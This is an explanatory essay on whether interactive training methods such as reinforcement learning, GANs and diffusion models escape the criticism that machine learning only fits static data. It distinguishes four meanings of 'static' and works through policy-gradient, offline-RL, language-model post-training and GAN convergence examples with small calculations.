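# Does interactive training free machine learning from the charge that it only processes static data?

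## What the charge says and four things "static" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. One program, for example, learns to sort photographs into cats and tigers from a folder of pictures that people labelled beforehand. Another learns a board game by playing many thousands of games and adjusting itself after each win or loss. The photographs stay the same throughout training, but the games change because the program plays differently as it improves.

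Critics of machine learning object that the whole field resembles the photograph sorter. They say it fits patterns to data that somebody fixed in advance, and that this limits what it can ever understand or do. A common reply is that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, gets its data by acting, as the game player does. People who make this reply often add other procedures in which a model generates or reacts to something during training. These include generative adversarial networks (GANs), where two networks train against each other; adversarial training, which feeds a model inputs altered to fool it; and diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. Whether the reply works depends on what "static" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least four ways.

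### How the two programs learn

The folder of labelled photographs is a dataset, a stored collection of examples. Statisticians treat it as a sample from a distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of photograph and label. If people took most of the pictures in zoos, tigers behind bars are common in the distribution and tigers in snow are rare. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, calls this the "passive prediction setting". The usual worry there is that the program will be used on pictures from a different distribution than the one its training pictures came from.

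The sorter itself is a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a photograph *x* and puts out a probability for each label. Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, and that measure is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label *y*. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss on that picture is about 0.11, and if it gave 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Over a dataset of *N* pictures the average loss is

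L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

where θ stands for all the weights together. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η a small number that sets the length of the step. Training consists of a great many such steps, usually on small batches of pictures at a time. Each step changes θ, and none of them changes the pictures or the labels.

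The game player has no labels to copy. In each position it chooses a move according to its policy, a rule (here again a neural network) that gives each available move a probability. The environment is whatever receives the move and responds to it, in this case the rules of the game and the opponent. It returns the next position and, at the end of the game, a reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training still uses gradient steps. In the simplest version, each step makes the moves of that game somewhat more probable after a win and less probable after a loss.

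So far this is much like sorting photographs, except that the program's own play produces the next batch of examples. Suppose the game is noughts and crosses, and the program at first opens at random, taking the centre square in about one game out of nine. If the centre wins more often, the program might open there in eight games out of ten after some training. Its first thousand games would hold about 110 centre openings, and its next thousand, after that training, about 800. The gradient steps change the weights, which changes the program's moves and therefore the data for later gradient steps.

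### Fixed dataset, fixed source, fixed world, fixed model

Researchers use "static" to criticize different things. A research group at Purdue University (2021) used "static ML" for training one model on one dataset, after which it fails on others. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, told an audience in 2025 that AI needs a source of data that is "not static but experiential", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The Purdue group was worried about a model that cannot cope when its inputs change, while Sutton was talking about where the inputs come from. A system could satisfy either demand and fail the other, so it is useful to give the two meanings separate names.

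A *fixed dataset* is a set of examples that is collected before training and does not change during it, such as the folder of cats and tigers. Reinforcement learning can also use a fixed dataset. Engineers sometimes train a policy only on a stored log of old games, so the policy never plays during training and the log never grows.

It is easy to train a program without a stored dataset. For example, a program could learn to recognise vehicles from a live roadside camera, with a person supplying the labels, and discard each picture after using it once. But the traffic would be the same if the program guessed differently or were not there. The traffic is a *fixed source*, a process that supplies new examples but whose output does not depend on what the learner does. A fixed source may be endless and very varied.

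The noughts-and-crosses program has neither a fixed dataset nor a fixed source, but it operates in a *fixed world*, where the rules, tasks and goals stay the same however it behaves. After a million games, the board still has nine squares and three in a row still wins. The researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same observation about simulators in *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2021). Lambert writes that the data from a simulator may be poor for the task but always came from the same system, while the real world changes.

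Recommendation systems may not learn from a fixed world, because their recommendations can change it. Lambert describes clicking on a YouTube topic after months or years of ignoring it and finding the next day's feed full of it. If the feed then shifts what the viewer wants to watch, the system has altered the tastes it is trying to predict. A world also isn't fixed if it changes for reasons unrelated to the learner, as it does in a pandemic.

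A *fixed model* is one whose weights no longer change once it is in use. A chess program that taught itself by play and now runs on a phone is a fixed model, even though it learned through interaction. Most of the commercial systems that Lambert discusses are also fixed between updates. A company deploys a model, collects data on how people respond, and trains a replacement hours, days or weeks later. One of the essay's examples is a model that rewrites email subject lines to keep wavering subscribers. It might learn that emojis win some of them back, while the same emojis begin to irritate subscribers who had been loyal. The subscribers are reacting to the model, but the model doesn't adjust to their reactions until the next retraining, so the damage continues until then. By contrast, a weather forecaster that adjusts its weights every night to the day's measurements is not a fixed model,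 but its source is fixed, since forecasts have no effect on rain.

### What the critics say

The best-known version of the charge comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for work on reasoning with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," Pearl said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The remark is less dismissive in context, because Pearl also said in the interview that he was very impressed that curve fitting had solved so many problems.

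Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes ordinary learning machines as tuning their parameters on a stream of input from the environment. He argues that a system which only optimises some property of observed data cannot determine what would happen if somebody intervened. This objection applies to the roadside camera as much as to the folder of photographs, so the charge is not about stored files either. Of the four senses of "static", a fixed source is closest to what Pearl means.

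The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gave a brief version of the common reply almost at once. Huszár's *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) calls the charge an overstatement that "conveniently ignores RL" (reinforcement learning). Huszár was otherwise persuaded that Pearl's causal methods were fundamental and that people in deep learning ought to know them.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith raise two different objections, that the world keeps changing and that a trained model is fixed. They write that human mental activity takes place in a "vast and ever-changing totality of environments", and they think it is impossible to collect representative training samples for things like conversation and ethics. They add that even "self-learning" models behave deterministically once engineers have trained and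 deployed them.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, focus more narrowly on the "passive models learned by generative AI systems." They contrast these with the models of living organisms, which have to control how their own actions affect their senses, and argue that this constant testing by action is essential to genuine understanding.

A program that learns chess by playing is at least an awkward case for Pearl's remark, since it acts and then observes what follows. Pezzulo and colleagues could easily accept it, because their complaint is about generative AI and bodies. It poses no problem for Landgrebe and Smith either. They call DeepMind's success at Go a stunning achievement, but attribute it to a setting that is confined and completely determined by rules. In the terms used here, they grant that the program's data did not come from a fixed source, but reply that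 its world was still fixed.

### Silver and Sutton's answer

David Silver and Sutton make the most ambitious reply, and they concede a good part of the charge. Silver led the reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind that produced AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), their chapter for an MIT Press volume on the design of intelligence, argues that training on human data can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot go beyond people in many of the areas that matter. They say that useful human data are running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that a theorem nobody has found yet is not in the data at all. They also assert that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurement of this.

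Silver and Sutton argue that generating more data does not solve the problem by itself, because "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". A program that writes arithmetic exercises of constant difficulty is one such procedure. Once a learner answers every exercise correctly with near certainty, its loss and gradient are close to zero, and another million exercises will hardly change its weights. Silver and Sutton want data that improve as the learner improves. They think interaction provides such data, because a stronger agent (a learner that acts) gets into situations that a weaker one never reached.

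Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, software that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the last. In 2024 the program reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its dataset was not fixed, since it generated about a thousand proofs for every human one. The source of the data was not fixed either, because what AlphaProof attempted depended on what it had already learned, though the rules of proof stayed the same throughout.

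Silver and Sutton do not think that is enough. They expect agents in the coming "era of experience" to differ from present systems in four ways, some of which concern the fixed world and the fixed model.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate in long streams of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. They imagine instead a health assistant that follows a person's sleep, exercise and diet over many months and adjusts its advice to the trend, or a scientific agent that pursues a new material for years. They are arguing here against the fixed model, and write that a "fixed AI system" can become badly adapted when hardware fails or society changes quickly, whereas a learning agent could adjust. But they also count it as adaptation when a model changes its behaviour because of feedback in its context, the text it currently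 has before it. A language model with frozen weights can do that within a conversation, and it is still a fixed model in the sense defined above.

They also want richer actions and observations, with agents that don't just exchange text with a user but also run code and see what happens, operate a computer through the same screen and controls that people use, or steer a telescope or a robotic arm. This extends the argument about fixed sources from board games to settings where actions have consequences that people care about.

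The chapter departs furthest from current practice in its treatment of rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that they rate highly. The model produces the answers, so the procedure is interactive in a plain sense. Silver and Sutton still class it as learning from human data, because the raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, and a model trained this way cannot find a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, an expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, but a report from someone who ate the cake is grounded, because that person is part of the environment.

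They also suggest that the reward itself could change. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a score, and the user's satisfaction would then correct how it combines them. The goal would no longer be fixed in advance, and to that extent the world wouldn't be either.

The last of the four features concerns planning and reasoning. Language models reason in human language and largely follow human examples. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of those stages by running experiments. An agent could do something similar with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent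 would use this model to plan and correct it whenever a prediction failed.

Silver and Sutton's position is therefore much narrower than the common reply. It does not support the idea that a procedure escapes the charge merely because something changes during training, and their chapter does not discuss GANs or diffusion models. They also do not treat the famous successes of reinforcement learning as sufficient. They assign AlphaZero and its relatives to an earlier "era of simulation", whose agents mastered closed problems with exactly defined rewards but never progressed to open-ended ones. The four features are a research programme, and the chapter reports no experiment that tests them together. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

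Interactive training is also difficult to carry out on physical systems. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports a discussion of this problem between Silver and two particle physicists on a panel in Heidelberg in September 2025. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described a job that a learning agent might in principle take over, controlling the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider. A wrong move would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning does well where experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go, but that any experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Silver agreed that the method belongs where an agent can learn from small mistakes to avoid large ones. In their chapter, Silver and Sutton similarly acknowledge that nobody can complete a drug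 trial overnight. Experience takes the least time and money to gather in simulators and proof checkers, which are fixed environments.

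## How reinforcement learning produces its own training data

The noughts-and-crosses program changed its own data because its weights determined its moves. The equations of reinforcement learning include this dependence, unlike the photograph sorter's. But some versions of reinforcement learning remove it, so a program trained by reinforcement learning may still have learned from fixed data.

### The loop and its objective

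*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that all standard reinforcement learning algorithms share. The learner observes a state, such as the position on the board, then acts and receives a new state and a reward. After one or more rounds, it uses its record of them to update the policy, then acts again.

The record of one attempt from start to finish is a trajectory, τ, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability is a product:

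p_θ(τ) = d(s₀) × Π π_θ(a_t | s_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here d(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy with weights θ picks action a_t in state s_t, and T is the probability that the environment produces the next state. In noughts and crosses, the starting state is always the empty board, and T gives the probabilities of the opponent's replies.

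The aim of training is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E_{τ∼p_θ} [R(τ)]

R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and E means the average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1.)

In the photograph sorter's loss, the weights appeared only in the network's predictions, and the average was over a list of pictures that did not depend on them. In J, the weights appear in p_θ, the distribution that supplies the data. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) the sample distribution stays fixed while the loss changes with the predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed while the sample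 distribution changes with the policy.

To improve the policy, the learner needs the gradient of J. It usually can't differentiate the rules of a game, but it can avoid having to. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) R(τ)

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the environment drop out because they do not contain θ. This leaves the policy gradient:

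∇J(θ) = E_{τ∼p_θ} [R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

A program can estimate the gradient ∇J without knowing the rules of the game. It plays some games, finds the change in weights that would make each move more probable, multiplies each change by the result of the game, and averages these products. It then updates its weights by θ ← θ + α∇J, where α sets the size of the step. This simplest version is called REINFORCE. Most programs refine it by crediting a move only with rewards that came after it, and by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, so that an average game leaves the policy roughly unchanged.

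### An example with two arms

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.2 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.8. The policy has a single weight, z, and picks B with probability p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start z = 0, so p = 0.5.

If p is the probability of picking B, the expected reward per pull is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, or 0.2 + 0.6p. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so at p = 0.5 the gradient with respect to z is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. A step of size 4 moves z from 0 to 0.6, which raises p from 0.5 to about 0.65.

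That calculation used the payout probabilities, which the program does not have, but it can estimate the gradient from its own pulls. In a typical first 100 pulls, it tries each arm 50 times, and B pays 40 times and A 10 times. At p = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for a pull of B and −0.5 for a pull of A. Pulls that paid nothing add nothing to the estimate, which is (40 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5)/100, or again 0.15.

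About 65 of the next 100 pulls are of B, up from about 50 in the first 100. Another step of the same size raises the number to about 76. The machine pays as it did before, so the whole change in the data comes from the learner. A stored log of the first 100 pulls would still contain about 50 pulls of B after any number of gradient steps.

### Replay buffers and offline learning

The pulls in this example are *on-policy data*, because the current version of the policy made them. Discarding such data after every update is wasteful, especially when a robot has spent an afternoon collecting it. Many programs therefore keep a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that drops its oldest entries when it is full. After two rounds at the slot machine, a buffer would hold 200 pulls, about 115 of them of arm B. Most of a buffer is usually *off-policy data*, meaning something other than the current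 policy produced it. Engineers have to choose the buffer's size carefully because, as Lambert's essay for Interconnects explains, a small buffer loses data that the learner still needs, and a large one gives too much weight to data that no longer matters.

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's trajectories, so a program that put old ones into the formula uncorrected would get a biased answer. Q-learning, another family of algorithms, avoids the problem by learning a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. For each recorded action, it moves Q(s, a) towards

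r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. It doesn't matter who chose the recorded action. For the slot machine, Q is simply an estimate of each arm's average payout, and pulls by a stranger are as useful for that as the program's own.

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is separate from the one between online and offline learning, though people often confuse them. Levine and colleagues point out that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data during training. A Q-learning program with a replay buffer is off-policy and online, and its data still depend on what it has learned. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program trains only on a fixed, stored dataset. Levine and colleagues show that Q-learning can be made offline with a small change to the algorithm, by filling the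 buffer beforehand and setting the number of new steps per round to zero.

There are good reasons to train a program on existing data instead of letting it collect its own by acting. In medicine, clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients, and using a half-trained one is out of the question. But a program can learn from hospital records of what doctors did and how the patients fared.

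What an offline learner can learn depends on what the doctors tried. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that such a learner does not know the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state, and cannot test its predictions about them. The log of 100 pulls is enough to show that B is the better arm because it contains 50 pulls of each. If it contained only pulls of A, no algorithm could use it to work out B's average reward. An online learner that sometimes tried B would soon be able to estimate it.

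A program can also draw the wrong conclusion about actions that its log does contain. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of an airline's record of ticket prices and sales. Both rise in the holiday season. If the record leaves out the season, a program may conclude that raising prices always raises sales. A program that set the prices itself, and raised some of them at random, could detect that its increases were driving customers away.

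### Is every update just supervised learning?

A critic may accept all this and still object that the data are a fixed batch at each gradient step. The 100 pulls have already happened, and the program fits its weights to them much as the sorter fits its weights to photographs.

*Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning* (Benhamou, 2019) shows formally that the expression REINFORCE uses has the same form as a classifier's loss if rewards take the place of labels. A classifier's loss multiplies each label by the logarithm of the predicted probability and adds up the results. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action.

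The policy gradient theorem helps to explain the resemblance. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

∇J = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

where d^π(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. One might expect another term for how a change in the policy shifts those visits, but there is none. To compute one step, a program can therefore treat the states it visited as given. After the step, though, d^π is different, and the program needs states from the new distribution to compute the next gradient in the same way.

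So the objection is correct about a single step. To see where it fails, suppose the slot machine program fits its policy completely to the pulls that paid, instead of taking one small step. The log contains 40 winning pulls of B and 10 of A. Ordinary supervised learning on these pulls chooses the probability p of pulling B that maximises 40 log p + 10 log(1 − p), which is p = 0.8. Training on the same log for another million steps leaves p at 0.8, because the program is imitating the mixture of winning pulls in the log.

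If the learner then makes 100 new pulls at p = 0.8, about 80 are of B, of which 64 pay, and 20 are of A, of which 4 pay. The same supervised fit now gives 64/68, or about 0.94, and one more round gives about 0.98. Each round is supervised learning on a fixed batch, but the sequence of rounds approaches the best policy, which training on the first batch alone does not. The example shows that repeating a supervised step on one batch differs from repeating it on batches that the learner keeps producing. It does not prove that new pulls were necessary, because a cleverer method could have compared the average payouts in the first log and switched to B at once.

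Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, use this alternation to describe reinforcement learning in general as a joint search for a good policy and good data. The policy step is supervised imitation of recorded actions. The data step searches for high-reward trajectories that are not too far from what the current policy would do, for example by running a noisy version of the policy and keeping the best 10% of the results. The data step can instead reweight old trajectories, which requires no further interaction. The account therefore covers both online and offline learning, and the phrase "supervised learning" in its title does not show that the data are fixed.

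*Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) argues that any problem with an optimal policy has an equivalent supervised problem, but that it is almost impossible to construct without already knowing an optimal policy. In noughts and crosses, people can write down the best move in every position, so they could give the learner good data at the start and skip the search. In an unsolved problem, nobody can supply the correct labels in advance because they are what the learner is trying to find.

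Benhamou also says that the analogy holds only as long as actions have little or no influence on the environment. The paper's own experiment meets this condition. A program sees the recent daily returns of Facebook shares and decides each day whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Its reward is a measure of return relative to risk. The historical prices are the same whatever the program does, so this is reinforcement learning from a fixed source, and the critic is right in this case.

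Wang and colleagues raise a subtler difficulty. Before the next 100 pulls, we could write down two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each pull. The program pulls B if the first number is below p, and the second number determines whether the arm pays. This list stays the same when p changes, and the policy affects only the pulls and rewards that result from it. Wang and colleagues do the same for a broad class of problems by drawing all the randomness before an episode begins. They can then use supervised learning theory to bound how far the average reward in training may differ from the expected reward, provided that the environment and the policy are "smooth", meaning that small changes have limited effects.

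Using a fixed list of random numbers does not make the training data fixed, because the list contains no experience. Somebody has to run the environment again to see what a new policy would earn from the same list, which is easy with a simulator but impossible with a patient who has already had the treatment. The method does rely on the environment's rules staying the same, however, and this gives some support to the charge that the world is fixed.

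### What is fixed when language models learn this way

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reinforcement learning loop in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory. Each token becomes part of the next state, so a different choice early in a proof can lead the model into text it would otherwise never have had to continue.

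When the model answers a single prompt without tools, the environment only supplies the prompt, appends each token to the text, and returns a score at the end. The responses change during training, but most of the rest usually stays the same.

| | Human-preference training | Training with verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Usually a set collected beforehand | Usually a set of problems collected beforehand |
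| Basis of the score | People's past choices between responses | Answer keys or test cases |
| What computes the score | A reward model, often frozen during this stage | A checking program |
| Responses | Change as the model changes | Change as the model changes |

In human-preference training, the model first writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers then use supervised learning on this fixed dataset of choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. If r₊ is the preferred response's score and r₋ the other's, the reward model's loss is −log sigmoid(r₊ − r₋), which falls as r₊ − r₋ grows.

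Next, in reinforcement learning, the current language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a gradient step makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No person needs to read these responses. If the language model begins to write in a way that the raters never saw, the frozen reward model's scores are still based on the old comparisons and may be inaccurate. For this reason, some developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, which makes it depend on the language model's behaviour too.

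Another common method skips this loop and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In its usual offline form, the method uses a fixed dataset, and Zhao and colleagues class it as off-policy. A chatbot that learned from human preferences therefore did not necessarily learn from its own new responses.

Verifier training replaces the reward model with a check. For a mathematics problem, a program might compare the final answer with a key. For code, it runs the response on test cases. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) give code +1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it runs but fails a test, −0.5 if it crashes or times out, and −1 if it does not compile.

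They compare each program with the others written for the same problem by subtracting the others' average reward from its own. Suppose four programs score 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1. The first gets 1 − (−0.53) = 1.53, so training makes it more probable. The last gets −1.13 and becomes less probable. The program that failed a test, scoring −0.1, gets about +0.07 because it still did slightly better than the average of the other three. They then rescale these numbers within the group. When all four programs earn the same reward, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of problems can therefore stop being useful, like the arithmetic exercises of constant difficulty, even though the responses are always new.

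In the usual online version, the model writes the programs, a computer runs them, and the updated model writes the next group. Anand and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of this, so they used 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems, along with the recorded outcome of each. Their loss is the standard one for REINFORCE:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ A_i log π_θ(y_i | x_i)

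where x_i is a problem, y_i a program and A_i its rescaled score. The formula would be the same if the model had written the programs itself. To tell whether the dataset is fixed, one has to know where the y_i came from.

The paper argues that its log may be close to on-policy at the start, because the models had learned from human-written code and probably write in a similar way. But the log is fixed, and the model's output becomes less like it as training continues. The models improved for a few passes through the data, and many collapsed when training went on too long.

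## What GANs, adversarial training and diffusion models do with a fixed set of examples

GANs, adversarial training and diffusion models usually learn from a fixed dataset, as offline reinforcement learning does, but more changes during their training than during the photograph sorter's. A GAN's feedback changes as it learns, adversarial training alters the pictures, and a diffusion model gets new random noise at every training step. Whether the charge applies to these methods depends on whether the changes add information that the dataset lacked.

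### The two players in a GAN

GANs go back to 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G takes in a list of random numbers, z, and puts out a picture, G(z). The discriminator D takes in a picture x, which may come from the dataset or from the generator, and puts out D(x), its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the dataset. Both networks train on the same quantity:

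V(D, G) = E_{x∼p_data} [log D(x)] + E_z [log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where p_data is the distribution of the real pictures. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it.

The two kinds of update alternate. The program draws a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and takes a gradient step on the discriminator's weights. It then generates a new batch and takes a step on the generator's weights. No real picture enters the generator. The program updates the generator by tracing the gradient back through the discriminator, which shows how each pixel of a generated picture would have to change to raise D's output. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude pictures with near certainty, where log(1 − D) is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a much stronger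 gradient.

GAN training has a lot in common with reinforcement learning. The generator produces an image, gets a score for it and adjusts, so its later outputs are different. The scoring changes too, because the discriminator is also learning. But in the earlier slot machine example, each pull gave the program new information about a machine outside it. The generator's scores come from the discriminator, whose only information about the world comes from the stored photographs.

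Mathematically, the stored photographs also determine where training should end. For any one picture x, the discriminator's best output maximises p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), where p_g is the distribution of generated pictures. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose 70% of the photographs show cats and 30% show tigers, the generator produces 90% cats and 10% tigers, and the discriminator can distinguish images only by species. Its best output is 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44, for a cat and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for a tiger, so the generator can improve its score by producing more tigers. If it overshoots and produces half of each, the best outputs become about 0.58 for cats and 0.38 for tigers, and the next updates favour cats. The best output is 0.5 for both species only when the generator also produces 70% cats.

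Goodfellow and colleagues prove this in general. With the best discriminator in place, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. An ideal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly. Although the feedback changes throughout training, the generator's optimum stays the same. If tigers are rare in the folder only because few photographers approached them, the ideal generator produces them just as rarely.

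A real program has a finite set of photographs, not the full distribution p_data. Strictly, the best generator for that set would return those photographs, each equally often. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a discriminator trained to completion on a finite dataset would overfit, which is one reason they alternate short training steps between the discriminator and the generator. They also acknowledge that their proofs do not cover real networks, because the proofs assume that the distribution p_g can be adjusted directly, while a program can only adjust weights.

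### A GAN with two weights

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, used a very small GAN to study how training can miss its destination. All the real data are at the number 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and gives a number x the score ψx, where a high score here means "fake". In the simplest version of this game

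V = ψθ

The discriminator raises V and the generator lowers it. The equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own weight, is at θ = ψ = 0. The gradient of V is ψ with respect to θ and θ with respect to ψ, so with a step size of 0.1 simultaneous updates are

θ ← θ − 0.1ψ
ψ ← ψ + 0.1θ

Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the first update leaves θ at 1 and raises ψ to 0.1. The second gives θ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.2. As ψ grows, θ falls faster, and after about 16 updates the generator reaches the correct answer, 0. But by then ψ is about 1.08, close to its largest value on this part of the path, so the next updates push θ below 0. θ can move back toward 0 only after ψ, the discriminator's slope, becomes negative.

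The squared distance from equilibrium after an update is

(θ − 0.1ψ)² + (ψ + 0.1θ)² = 1.01(θ² + ψ²)

Each update therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 100 updates take it from 1 to about 1.64. The two weights spiral outwards, repeatedly passing the right answer for θ. A smaller step only makes the spiral grow more slowly. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates circle the equilibrium without approaching it, and they proved that some other changes, such as a penalty on the steepness of the discriminator, do make training converge near the equilibrium. In this game, adding a penalty of ψ²/2 changes the second update to ψ ← ψ + 0.1(θ − ψ), and 100 updates bring the distance from 1 to below 0.01.

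So a GAN is a dynamic system in the mathematical sense, and sometimes an unstable one. But the only fact about the world in this game is that the data are at 0, which was in the equations before the first update. Training can circle the equilibrium a thousand times without adding any information about the world. It is right to call a GAN's weights and feedback dynamic, but its data are still static, as critics of machine learning say.

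### How much of the data GANs covered

Larger GANs may also produce less variety than their data contains. A 2017 theoretical analysis by Sanjeev Arora and others showed that a discriminator of limited size may fail to detect this lack of variety. If the discriminator has size *n*, a generator that produces only about n log n/ε² different pictures can bring the training objective to within ε of its best value.

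Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test whether this happened in practice. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked by eye whether any pair showed the same face.

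Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a widely used GAN, contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that it could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, although its training set had more than 200,000 pictures. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training picture, so the GAN had not just memorised its data. For another GAN, duplicates appeared at that rate in batches of about 1,000, which suggests around a million distinct faces. A third GAN, trained on small pictures of everyday objects, produced duplicates in batches of no more than 50 cars or frogs, but for birds and ships the batches had to be about 500. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes, and the variety of faces grew roughly in line with discriminator size before levelling off. Their test can underestimate variety if a generator produces one picture very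 often and is otherwise varied, though that repetition would also be a fault.

These results describe the GANs of 2017. A common test since then uses pictures of three stacked handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 combinations. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) reports that DCGAN produces 99 of them, while its new GAN produces all 1,000. Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to result in poor coverage. But covering all 1,000 combinations still means matching the dataset more fully, which was also the goal of the earlier GANs.

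### Adversarial networks in current image and language models

Diffusion models have taken over much of image generation, but GANs still have the advantage of producing a picture in one pass through the network. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports an FID score of 2.18 on a standard set of small photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower scores are better. The best diffusion model in the paper's comparison scored 1.35, but it used 250 steps with two network evaluations each.

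Many developers now combine the two methods by training a diffusion model and then using a discriminator to turn it into a generator that needs only one or a few steps. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes a generator that first imitates a diffusion model and then trains adversarially against real pictures. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several similar methods for video, including one that produces frames fast enough for live streaming.

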